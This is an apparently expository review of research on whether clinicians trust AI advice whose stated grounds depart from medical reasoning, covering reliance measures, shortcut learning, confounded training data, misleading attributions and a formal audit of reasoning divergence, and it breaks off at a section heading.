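# Clinicians' Trust in AI Advice That Departs from Clinical Reasoning, and Whether Explanations Can Repair It

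## What does it mean to trust AI advice, and how is that trust measured?

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk of deterioration or a drug dose. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), which here means that their rules were extracted by a training procedure from the records, images or text of earlier patients, rather than written by hand. The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it, so the advice helps a patient only if the clinician follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. This is difficult when the advice may well be correct but the grounds for it look wrong, irrelevant or unintelligible to someone with medical training.

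In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians the records of four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians thought aloud while choosing doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. An AI system recommended doses, and at one stage a bar chart showed the five measurements that had most influenced its advice. One physician with more than ten years in intensive care was puzzled to see blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, on the chart. The physician had assumed that the advice was based on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which doctors have long used as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Another physician asked why a low blood urea nitrogen "would lead to starting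 fluids and not vasopressors", found no answer, and went against the advice.

The question was fair. A high value can be a sign of dehydration, so a low one is, if anything, a reason not to give fluid. But the dose may still have been right. Old records cannot show how a patient would have fared under a treatment they never received, so we cannot tell from them whether the advice the physician rejected was good.

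### How a clinician and a model arrive at an answer

Experienced clinicians usually start by recognizing a familiar pattern. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, describe the memory structures behind this recognition as illness scripts, which link a disease to the people who tend to get it, its cause in the body and the signs that follow. In their example, a young woman clutches the left side of her head and says that her headache started slowly. The doctor's migraine script comes to mind at once, and the doctor expects other symptoms such as throbbing pain and a dislike of light. If she turns out to have a fever, which doesn't fit that script, a brain abscess script also comes to mind, and the doctor slows down to look for findings that would distinguish the two. Doctors call the list of diagnoses still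 under consideration the differential diagnosis.

Researchers call this testing of early guesses against findings hypothetico-deductive reasoning. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* reports that novices do it as well as experts. Lubarsky and colleagues attribute the experts' advantage to what they know and how they have organised it, rather than to better problem-solving skills. In *Transforming clinical reasoning*, Greengrass (2026) fits the same facts into the two-system account common in psychology, in which a fast, intuitive system matches patterns and a slow, deliberate one checks the matches.

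The scripts rest on knowledge of physiology. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, medical students in their first years laboriously explain symptoms one at a time from their mechanisms, and practice with clinical problems gradually reorganises that knowledge. Doctors can still use the causal theory, though. *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses* argues that a diagnosis of heart failure explains a patient's swollen legs because the doctor can draw on a wider theory of how a weak heart makes fluid collect there. In sepsis with low blood pressure, recognising the pattern and reasoning from physiology lead to the same routine, which the guidelines also recommend. Doctors give fluid first, typically around 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, then vasopressors if the pressure does not recover.

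The model behind the sepsis advice worked differently. Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt a well-known system, the AI Clinician, from the records of 18,143 patients. The procedure divides each stay into four-hour blocks and sorts the blocks into 750 states by vital signs, laboratory values and similar data. Each state allows 25 actions, which combine one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. An algorithm rewards survival, penalizes death, and uses the recorded stays to estimate which action in each state leads to the best outcome on average. For a new patient, the model recommends the action that scored best for the patient's state, and no step in the procedure uses the idea that fluid refills an underfilled circulation.

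The bar chart therefore scored only the measurements that had placed the patient in a state, not the further step from that state to the dose. The physician who wanted to know why low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluid could not have found out from the chart, whether or not the advice was sound.

An image classifier passes pixel values through many layers of calculations tuned by training, and a large language model generates its answer one piece of text at a time. Training usually rewards a good output regardless of how the model reached it, so a correct answer does not prove sound reasoning. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes this point about systems with near-perfect examination scores. The outputs are also estimates about populations, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* stresses,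 while the clinician has one patient to treat.

Clinicians' own reasoning is not fully transparent either. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, a perspective by infectious disease doctors, describes models that predict candidaemia, a yeast infection of the bloodstream, from nonspecific features. The models predict it about as well as classical risk scores do, but nobody can explain their predictions in clinical terms. The paper also reports the counterargument that expert doctors, too, act on subtle cues they cannot fully describe.

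### Disagreement about the decision and disagreement about the grounds

The physician in the sepsis study disagreed with the system about both what to do and why. The first is a recommendation conflict, in which the AI's advice differs from what the clinician would have decided alone. The second is reasoning divergence, in which the AI's reasons differ from the clinician's, whether or not they reach the same conclusion. Suppose a patient with sepsis has low blood pressure and is passing little urine. The doctor would give fluid because of those two signs.

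| | Same grounds | Different grounds (reasoning divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | The system recommends fluid, and its chart puts low blood pressure and low urine output at the top. | The system recommends fluid, but its chart puts blood urea nitrogen and chloride at the top, which the doctor thinks beside the point. |
| **Different decision (recommendation conflict)** | The system recommends a vasopressor and no fluid, with low blood pressure and low urine output at the top of its chart. | The system recommends a vasopressor and no fluid, with blood urea nitrogen and chloride at the top of its chart. |

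When the AI and the doctor rely on the same signs but reach different decisions, the doctor can recheck the signs, as they would after disagreeing with a colleague. When they reach the same decision on different grounds, the treatment stays the same, but the doctor may think less of the system afterward, or may be reassured by the agreement and never look at the chart. When both the decision and the grounds differ, the doctor has neither agreement nor a shared argument to go on. Divergence also depends on what the screen shows. Without an explanation, clinicians guess the system's grounds, like the physician who assumed that the dose was based on central venous pressure.

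An experiment outside medicine suggests that people judge an adviser's recommendation and its reasoning separately. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 adults fill in a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that would mean less time with one's children. Three chatbot advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values, one recommended the same option for other reasons, and one argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants most often wanted to consult the last of these (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they considered the same advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to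 38% when it would act on their behalf.

The dilemmas in Park and colleagues' study had no right answer, and participants chose whom to ask rather than what to do. A doctor with a deteriorating patient may have quite different priorities. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, which is a rough guide to what that person would have chosen.

### Four kinds of explanation

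Developers have tried several ways to show what a system's output is based on. A feature attribution scores how much each input, such as age or a blood test, contributed to a particular output. The common method SHAP, which produced the sepsis chart, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly. It averages how much the prediction changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the others. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* warns that such scores describe the model's prediction and do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism or a cause.

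A heat map does a similar job for images. It colours the regions that most influenced the output, so a radiologist can see whether they fall on the suspected tumour or on the edge of the film. It does not show what about those regions mattered.

An explanation by similar cases shows the clinician earlier patients or images, usually from the training data, with their known diagnosis or outcome. The clinician can compare these with the present case, much as a doctor might recall a past patient.

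Written reasoning, or a chain-of-thought explanation, is the step-by-step text a language model gives with its answer. Because it reads like a colleague's note, readers can easily confuse its plausibility (how convincing they find it) with its faithfulness (how accurately it describes what produced the answer).

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research treats trust as an attitude. The standard definition, from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See (2004), is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated five statements about a system they had just used, including "I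 believe in the system."

Reliance is whether, or how far, the clinician's decision moves towards the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser to illustrate how reliance differs from trust. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice.

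When studies measure both trust and reliance, people who trust the AI more also tend to rely on it more, but the link is loose. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so trust explained less than a fifth of the variation. The link was weaker among the dermatologists, where trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice.

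Doctors' ratings of explanations are also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite and showed them four explanations at once beside each recommended dose. How useful the doctors said an explanation was had no relation to how often they looked at it. A study of 19 doctors could have missed a modest relation, but the finding is a reason not to treat usefulness ratings as evidence that doctors use the explanations.

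Calibration is the match between how reliable a clinician thinks the advice is and how reliable it actually is. A doctor who believes a system is right nine times in ten, when it is right seven times in ten, trusts it too much, even if that doctor gives lukewarm answers on a trust scale. But knowing how reliable the system is on average is not enough to decide whether to follow its advice for the next patient. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this decision depends on the kind of errors the system makes. If the errors are random, nothing about a case indicates that the advice is wrong, so the best policy is to always follow the system if it is better than the human on average and never follow it if it is worse. If the errors are systematic (for example, the system does badly on patients with kidney failure), a clinician who spots the pattern can do better than either the clinician or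 the system alone. Appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is possible only to the extent that such patterns exist and people can see them.

### Measures of reliance

For a quantity such as a dose, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

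weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor first sets fluid at 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150. The doctor has moved 50 of the 200 ml an hour between the first dose and the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 50/200 = 0.25. Zero means the doctor ignored the advice, one means the doctor adopted it, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from it. Nagendran and colleagues applied the formula to doses of fluid and vasopressor, and Küper and colleagues applied it to a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign".

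The ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 290, sees 300 and ends at 310 gets a weight of 2, and one who starts at exactly 300 gets no weight because the formula divides by zero. Küper and colleagues handled extreme values by cutting the scale off at −1 and 1. A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't account for whether the advice is correct. A weight of 0.25 means the doctor made only a quarter of the needed correction if 300 ml an hour was the right dose, but if that dose would have flooded the lungs of a patient with a failing heart, the best possible weight was zero.

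To account for correctness, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for decisions with a right and a wrong answer. Both require the clinician to make an initial decision before seeing the advice and a final one afterwards.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician held firm.

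Each measure runs from 0 to 1. A low value of the first indicates under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and a low value of the second indicates over-reliance (following wrong advice). Both measures leave out cases in which the clinician and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the advice or kept the same opinion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) show that the traditional method counts a case as over-reliance when the person and the AI started with the same wrong answer and the person kept it, although the advice had changed nothing. They also reject two popular statistics as evidence of appropriate reliance, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch after seeing its advice, because neither takes account of who was right.

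The pair of measures requires a known right answer. A biopsy can supply one for a skin lesion, but nobody has one for a sepsis dose, so Sivaraman and colleagues could report only how often clinicians' choices matched the AI's recommendation, the treatment the real patient had received, and the majority view of senior colleagues who had seen no AI. Nagendran and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing recommendations that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The two-step procedure is also somewhat artificial, since a doctor on a ward may see the advice before forming any view. Committing to an answer first may also make people more reluctant to change it. Most of the evidence comes from laypeople, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

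### Why more trust is not an improvement in itself

An example with made-up numbers shows what an average can hide. A doctor decides 100 yes-or-no cases and is right at first in 70 of them, while the system is right in 80. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6, and the doctor leaves all of those answers alone. They disagree in the other 38 cases, with the system right in 24 and the doctor right in 14. The hospital then adds an explanation to the advice, and the doctor finds it persuasive.

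| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (of 24) | 6 | 12 |
| Held firm against wrong advice (of 14) | 12 | 6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Switched to the advice, right or wrong (of 38) | 8 | 20 |
| Final decisions correct (of 100) | 74 | 74 |

The doctor now follows the system in 20 disagreements instead of 8. A trust questionnaire would probably detect the change, and so would an average weight of advice if the decisions were doses. The patients as a group are no better off, because the advice now leads to six more right decisions and six more wrong ones. In both columns, the doctor and the system together do worse than the system alone, which would have got 80 right. A doctor who followed all the good advice and rejected all the bad would have got 94. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance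 appropriate only if the pair outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone.

Real experiments have found the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The intervals were wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the gain, 1.0 to 24.6% for the loss) and the comparison groups differ, so the loss can't simply be subtracted from the gain. Still, a study that reported only the gain would have missed the loss. Trust followed the same pattern among the dermatologists. They seldom changed their decisions overall, but those who reported more trust switched to correct advice more often and resisted wrong advice less often.

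Scores that combine responses to right and wrong advice into one number need the same caution, because they rise whenever people follow more advice from a system that is usually right, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the study did not detect a difference between the explanations' effect on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice, though it could have missed a modest one.

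Research on clinicians has rarely measured whether their trust matches the AI's competence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together in health care, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 57 explicitly measured trust. Self-report was used in 41, observed behaviour in 17 and a calibration metric in six, with some studies using more than one method. The most common finding, in 28 studies, was higher trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Only 11 studies reported that clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence, and at least five of those must have concluded this without a calibration metric, since only six studies used one.

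Most of the other 46 studies had no measure that could have shown whether trust was well calibrated. Ten studies in the review described miscalibration or other harm from trust, including clinicians who accepted wrong recommendations and clinicians who dismissed useful alerts. Strong and colleagues warn against reading a rise in reported trust as a sign of well-calibrated reliance. Of 53 studies with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these features made the output easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate, while 22 found that the format mattered and that some styles added mental effort or led to over-reliance. At least seven studies reported both.

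## Why would an accurate model reason differently from a doctor?

A chart like the one in the sepsis study can look wrong for different reasons. The training records may reflect how doctors treated earlier patients, an X-ray may contain information that no radiologist can see, or the chart may represent a sound calculation poorly. All three have happened with medical models, and a doctor usually can't tell from the screen which one is the cause.

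### Associations created by treatment

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A less accurate system, designed to give readable results, produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

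In the abstract of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was correct about the low risk among patients who had received this care, but using it to send patients home would be dangerous because they would miss the treatment that had kept the earlier patients alive.

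The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but decided not to use the neural networks on patients because it was more worried about patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model also scored asthma as protective, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

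When Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in 2015, with 14,199 patients and a newer kind of readable model, they found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Caruana (2022) adds in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is a good one for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

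Cholesterol causes a similar problem in current models. Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to people at high risk of heart disease, and chronic illness can also lower cholesterol. Low cholesterol in the records can therefore be associated with a high risk of death. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a reduction in cholesterol for participants in a study of 6,814 American adults. Conventional machine-learning models predicted that this would raise the risk of cardiovascular death for 46% to 100% of them, whereas randomized trials have found that lowering cholesterol reduces the risk.

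The researchers also built a model whose weights had to agree with published evidence about established risk factors. When they lowered "bad" (LDL) cholesterol by 1 mmol per litre, this model multiplied the risk by 0.865, almost exactly the 0.86 found in trials. The constraints also made the model more accurate in this study, raising the AUC from 0.789 to 0.807. In a larger group of people screened for lung cancer, the constrained model was only as accurate as conventional models trained on data from all 33 hospitals. Yet conventional models in that group predicted that reducing risk factors such as smoking would raise the risk for up to half of the patients, an error that accuracy scores alone can fail to reveal.

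### Signals that people cannot see

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also worked on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

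The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and they still performed well on images filtered so heavily that a person could not make out any anatomy. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. A heat map would therefore be little help to a doctor here, because the signal is spread across the image and nobody knows what to look for in the coloured parts.

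Gichoya and colleagues trained these models to predict race, so the experiment shows that the images contain this information, not that a model trained to detect disease uses it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but that their predictions of race were weaker and did not carry over well to other institutions. The models seemed to predict race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

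Some signals that doctors can't see in medical images are still medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predicted smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and others that predicted from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt. Such models may be useful because they don't read images as a doctor would.

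### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no dependable link to the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes one in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861.

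A network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. A pneumonia-detection model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of cases.

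| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model appeared more accurate at the hospitals it was trained on but did worse elsewhere. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the drop in the two unbalanced rows is too large to be due to chance.

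The same thing happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took their COVID-positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections therefore predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models this way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Heat maps often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between positive and negative images to test whether the models relied on them. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

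Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one dataset to the other, so shortcuts may also account for some of the accuracy that remained on outside data. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and this might work in any hospital. But it would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

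The X-ray networks in these studies are now old, but newer models can learn the same kind of shortcut if the data contain one. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points to a widely used set of brain scans in which the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

### Information the model does not have

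Sometimes the doctor has information about the patient that the model lacks. Zech and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. A diagnosis of pneumonia requires suggestive symptoms as well as an abnormal X-ray, but their model had neither the patient's history nor the examination findings. Without data on symptoms such as fever or cough, such a model has to rely entirely on the image.

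A model may still pick up indirect evidence of what a doctor saw. Caruana and colleagues found an example in blood urea nitrogen, the test that puzzled the physicians in the sepsis study. The pneumonia records used a value of 0 when nobody had measured it, and the model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The model had no record of how a patient looked, but it could use the doctor's decision not to order the test. An attribution chart that listed blood urea nitrogen as a reason for such a patient's low risk would seem absurd, because the patient never had the test.

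A model can be accurate without information that a doctor would want. The lung-screening data that Lai and colleagues used had no measurements of blood pressure, cholesterol or kidney function, all of which a doctor would want before estimating someone's risk of dying from heart disease. Their model used other information, including calcium in the arteries on CT scans, and predicted about 2% more cardiovascular deaths over ten years than occurred. It also outperformed three standard risk calculators, but that comparison favored the model because the researchers had to fill in the calculators' missing measurements with standard values.

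### Explanations that misdescribe a sound model

A model can also reason much as a doctor would and still appear not to. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) found an example in the UCI Heart Disease data, which students and researchers have used to test methods since around 1990. The documentation lists four types of chest pain, from 1 for typical angina (pain behind the breastbone that comes on with exertion and goes away with rest) to 4 for no symptoms, but the stored codes run the other way, so patients coded 4 are the ones with typical angina.

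Pattabhi confirmed this in two ways. The regression results that the original researchers published for the Cleveland patients can be reproduced only by reversing the codes, and in the raw records from three other sites, 93% to 96% of the patients coded 4 had all three features of typical angina. The mistake doesn't affect a logistic regression model's predictions, which are the same whatever the categories are called. But a doctor given an explanation that uses the documented names will read that having no chest pain is a strong sign of heart disease, when the model gave that weight to typical angina, as any cardiologist would.

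Pattabhi then checked a random sample of papers that had used SHAP on these data. Of the 32 that stated whether a type of chest pain indicated higher or lower risk, 25 had it backwards, 22 of them because of the documentation. Nine of those 22 gave a medical reason for the reversed result. One of them stated that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". This suggests that people who expect a model to find surprising things can explain almost any surprising result. None of the 124 papers that Pattabhi could read mentioned the reversal.

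Wrong labels do more damage when a model receives them as text. Pattabhi gave the small language model Qwen2.5-7B each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain in words. Its AUC rose from 0.458 with the documented labels, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.789 with the corrected ones.

Correct labels don't prevent all misunderstandings, because an input can matter to a calculation without having any connection to the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Let s be the quantity of interest and d a disturbance, and suppose that the model receives two inputs:

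x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The model can recover s exactly by calculating x₁ − x₂. The weights are 1 and −1, so both inputs appear equally important, although x₂ contains no information about s. Suppose a clinic weighs a patient in a wheelchair and then weighs the empty wheelchair. To find the patient's weight, a model has to subtract the second figure from the first, and an attribution chart might list the wheelchair's weight as a major factor. The doctor would know that the wheelchair has no bearing on the patient's health and might wrongly conclude that the model had made a mistake. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) cites ample evidence that popular attribution methods give importance to suppressors.

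Heat maps can also fail by marking regions that the output does not depend on. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps from medical vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. Its three tests involved comparing the marked regions with areas outlined by radiologists and covering small patches of the image to see which ones changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

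It is often unclear whether a language model reasoned badly or only explained its reasoning badly. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), four open models answered questions from the Spanish examination for specialist training and gave a reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Between 13% and 38% of their correct answers came with a clinically wrong reason for rejecting another option, and the models were no less confident in those answers. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because reasons about negatively worded options were sometimes misread during grading. *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch between answers and reasons in the diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis.

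These open models were small, and stronger ones seem to do better. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten leading models on their diagnoses and on how well their written reasoning matched an expert panel's. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. A model could still reach a diagnosis in one way and then write the justification an expert would expect, so this result does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the study concludes that it does. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination to test whether the concepts named in an explanation had influenced the answer. Explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones.

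### A formal test of reasoning divergence

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose detecting divergence with abductive explanations instead of attribution scores. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision. Any other patient with the same values for those features would get the same decision, whatever else their record contained, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee.

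They compare these explanations with critical symptoms. A symptom, or combination of symptoms, is critical if it is enough on its own for clinicians to diagnose the disease. Under their strict definition, the model's decision about a patient with a critical symptom aligns with clinical reasoning only if the model diagnoses the disease and every abductive explanation of that decision includes the critical symptom.

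Take a model that says "disease" if symptom c is present, or if a and b are both present. Clinicians regard c as critical. A patient with all three symptoms has two abductive explanations:

- {c}, because c guarantees the diagnosis whatever a and b are.
- {a, b}, because together they guarantee it even without c, and neither does so alone.

The diagnosis is right, and c would have been enough to produce it. But {a, b} does not include c, so the case counts as misaligned.

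The audit checks every patient who has the critical symptom. If the model predicts "no disease", the case is a misclassification. Otherwise, the audit sets the critical symptom aside and checks whether the patient's other features still guarantee the diagnosis. If they don't, the case is aligned. If they do, the case is misaligned, and the audit removes unnecessary features one at a time until it has a minimal set. For the patient above, a and b still guarantee the diagnosis without c, so the case is misaligned.

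Sonna and Grastien applied this to three simple kinds of model: a single-layer neural network, logistic regression and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. They converted every feature to a yes-or-no value. They identified the critical symptoms by searching the training data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis, rather than by asking clinicians. They acknowledge that such rules need careful validation before anyone trusts them.

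| Dataset | Critical property found in the data | Patients who had it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569 tumours) | Few concave points in the outline of the cell nuclei, and low texture | 180 | No misclassifications. About 14% of cases aligned for the best model, fewer for the others |
| Heart disease (303 patients) | A woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy | 37 | No misclassifications. Under 6% of cases misaligned for the best model, about 14% for the worst |
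| Mental health (1,242 employees) | A combination of five features | 16 | Too few cases, so no audit |

For mental health, the models predicted whether an employee in the technology industry had sought treatment, and the researchers reported only which features appeared most often in the models' explanations. The most frequent was US citizenship for two models and medical coverage for the neural network. Both could well affect whether someone can get treatment, but neither is a symptom, so this looks like another association that is real in the data but has little to do with illness.

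In the breast cancer and heart disease results, the "positive" patients seem to be the healthy ones. Sonna and Grastien count 357 positive cases of breast cancer, but *Breast cancer wisconsin (diagnostic) dataset* lists 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. The critical property also fits this reading, since smooth outlines are typical of benign cells. In the heart data they count 165 positive cases, but going by Pattabhi's figures, 139 patients had heart disease and 164 did not. Pattabhi also notes that one 303-row copy of the data in circulation has the outcome reversed. No visible calcium in the major vessels would also be a strange reason to diagnose heart disease. The procedure works equally well for either class, but the results probably describe how the models recognise healthy people. If so, they are not evidence about whether the models use the symptoms from which doctors diagnose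 cancer or heart disease.

### Is the criterion too strict?

Even with the right labels, the strict definition would class a good deal of sound reasoning as "misaligned". Doctors can diagnose diabetes from two HbA1c results in the diabetic range (c), or from symptoms such as thirst and weight loss (a) together with a very high blood sugar reading at any time of day (b). HbA1c is a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. A model that uses both rules follows the guidelines, yet it passes the test for a patient with c alone and fails for a patient with all three, who has more evidence of the disease.

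A doctor would also fail the strict test, because it counts any second way of reaching the diagnosis as a fault. In Sonna and Grastien's own account, clinicians who find no critical symptom gather other evidence and may still reach the diagnosis. The audit also used only one critical property for each dataset, so it would have marked a case as misaligned even if the model reached its answer in another way that doctors use. This may explain much of the low score on breast cancer, where several features, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure nearly the same thing and give a model many ways to reach the same answer.

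Sonna and Grastien recognise the difficulty and suggest a relaxed definition, under which one abductive explanation that includes the critical symptom is enough. The diagnosis of the patient with a, b and c then meets the definition. But suppose the model diagnoses disease if c is present or if the X-ray has a certain hospital's metal token in the corner. A patient with both has the explanations {c} and {token}. The strict definition rejects this diagnosis, but the relaxed one accepts it, even though the token would have produced it without any symptoms.

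The strict definition therefore rejects sound alternative reasoning along with shortcuts, and the relaxed one accepts both. To tell them apart, someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the other explanation is a good reason to diagnose the disease. Sonna and Grastien did not ask clinicians to do this or test whether seeing abductive explanations changes what clinicians trust or decide.

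## Is it reasonable to doubt a correct answer because its reasoning looks wrong?

A doctor deciding whether to follow AI advice does not yet know whether it is correct. The doctor has the recommendation, an explanation that looks wrong, and some idea of how often the system is right. Doubt is reasonable if the explanation is a sign that the system is less likely than usual to be right about this patient. Even if it is not, the doctor may need better grounds than the system offers, because patients, colleagues and courts can ask for the reasons behind a decision.

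### When an odd explanation is evidence

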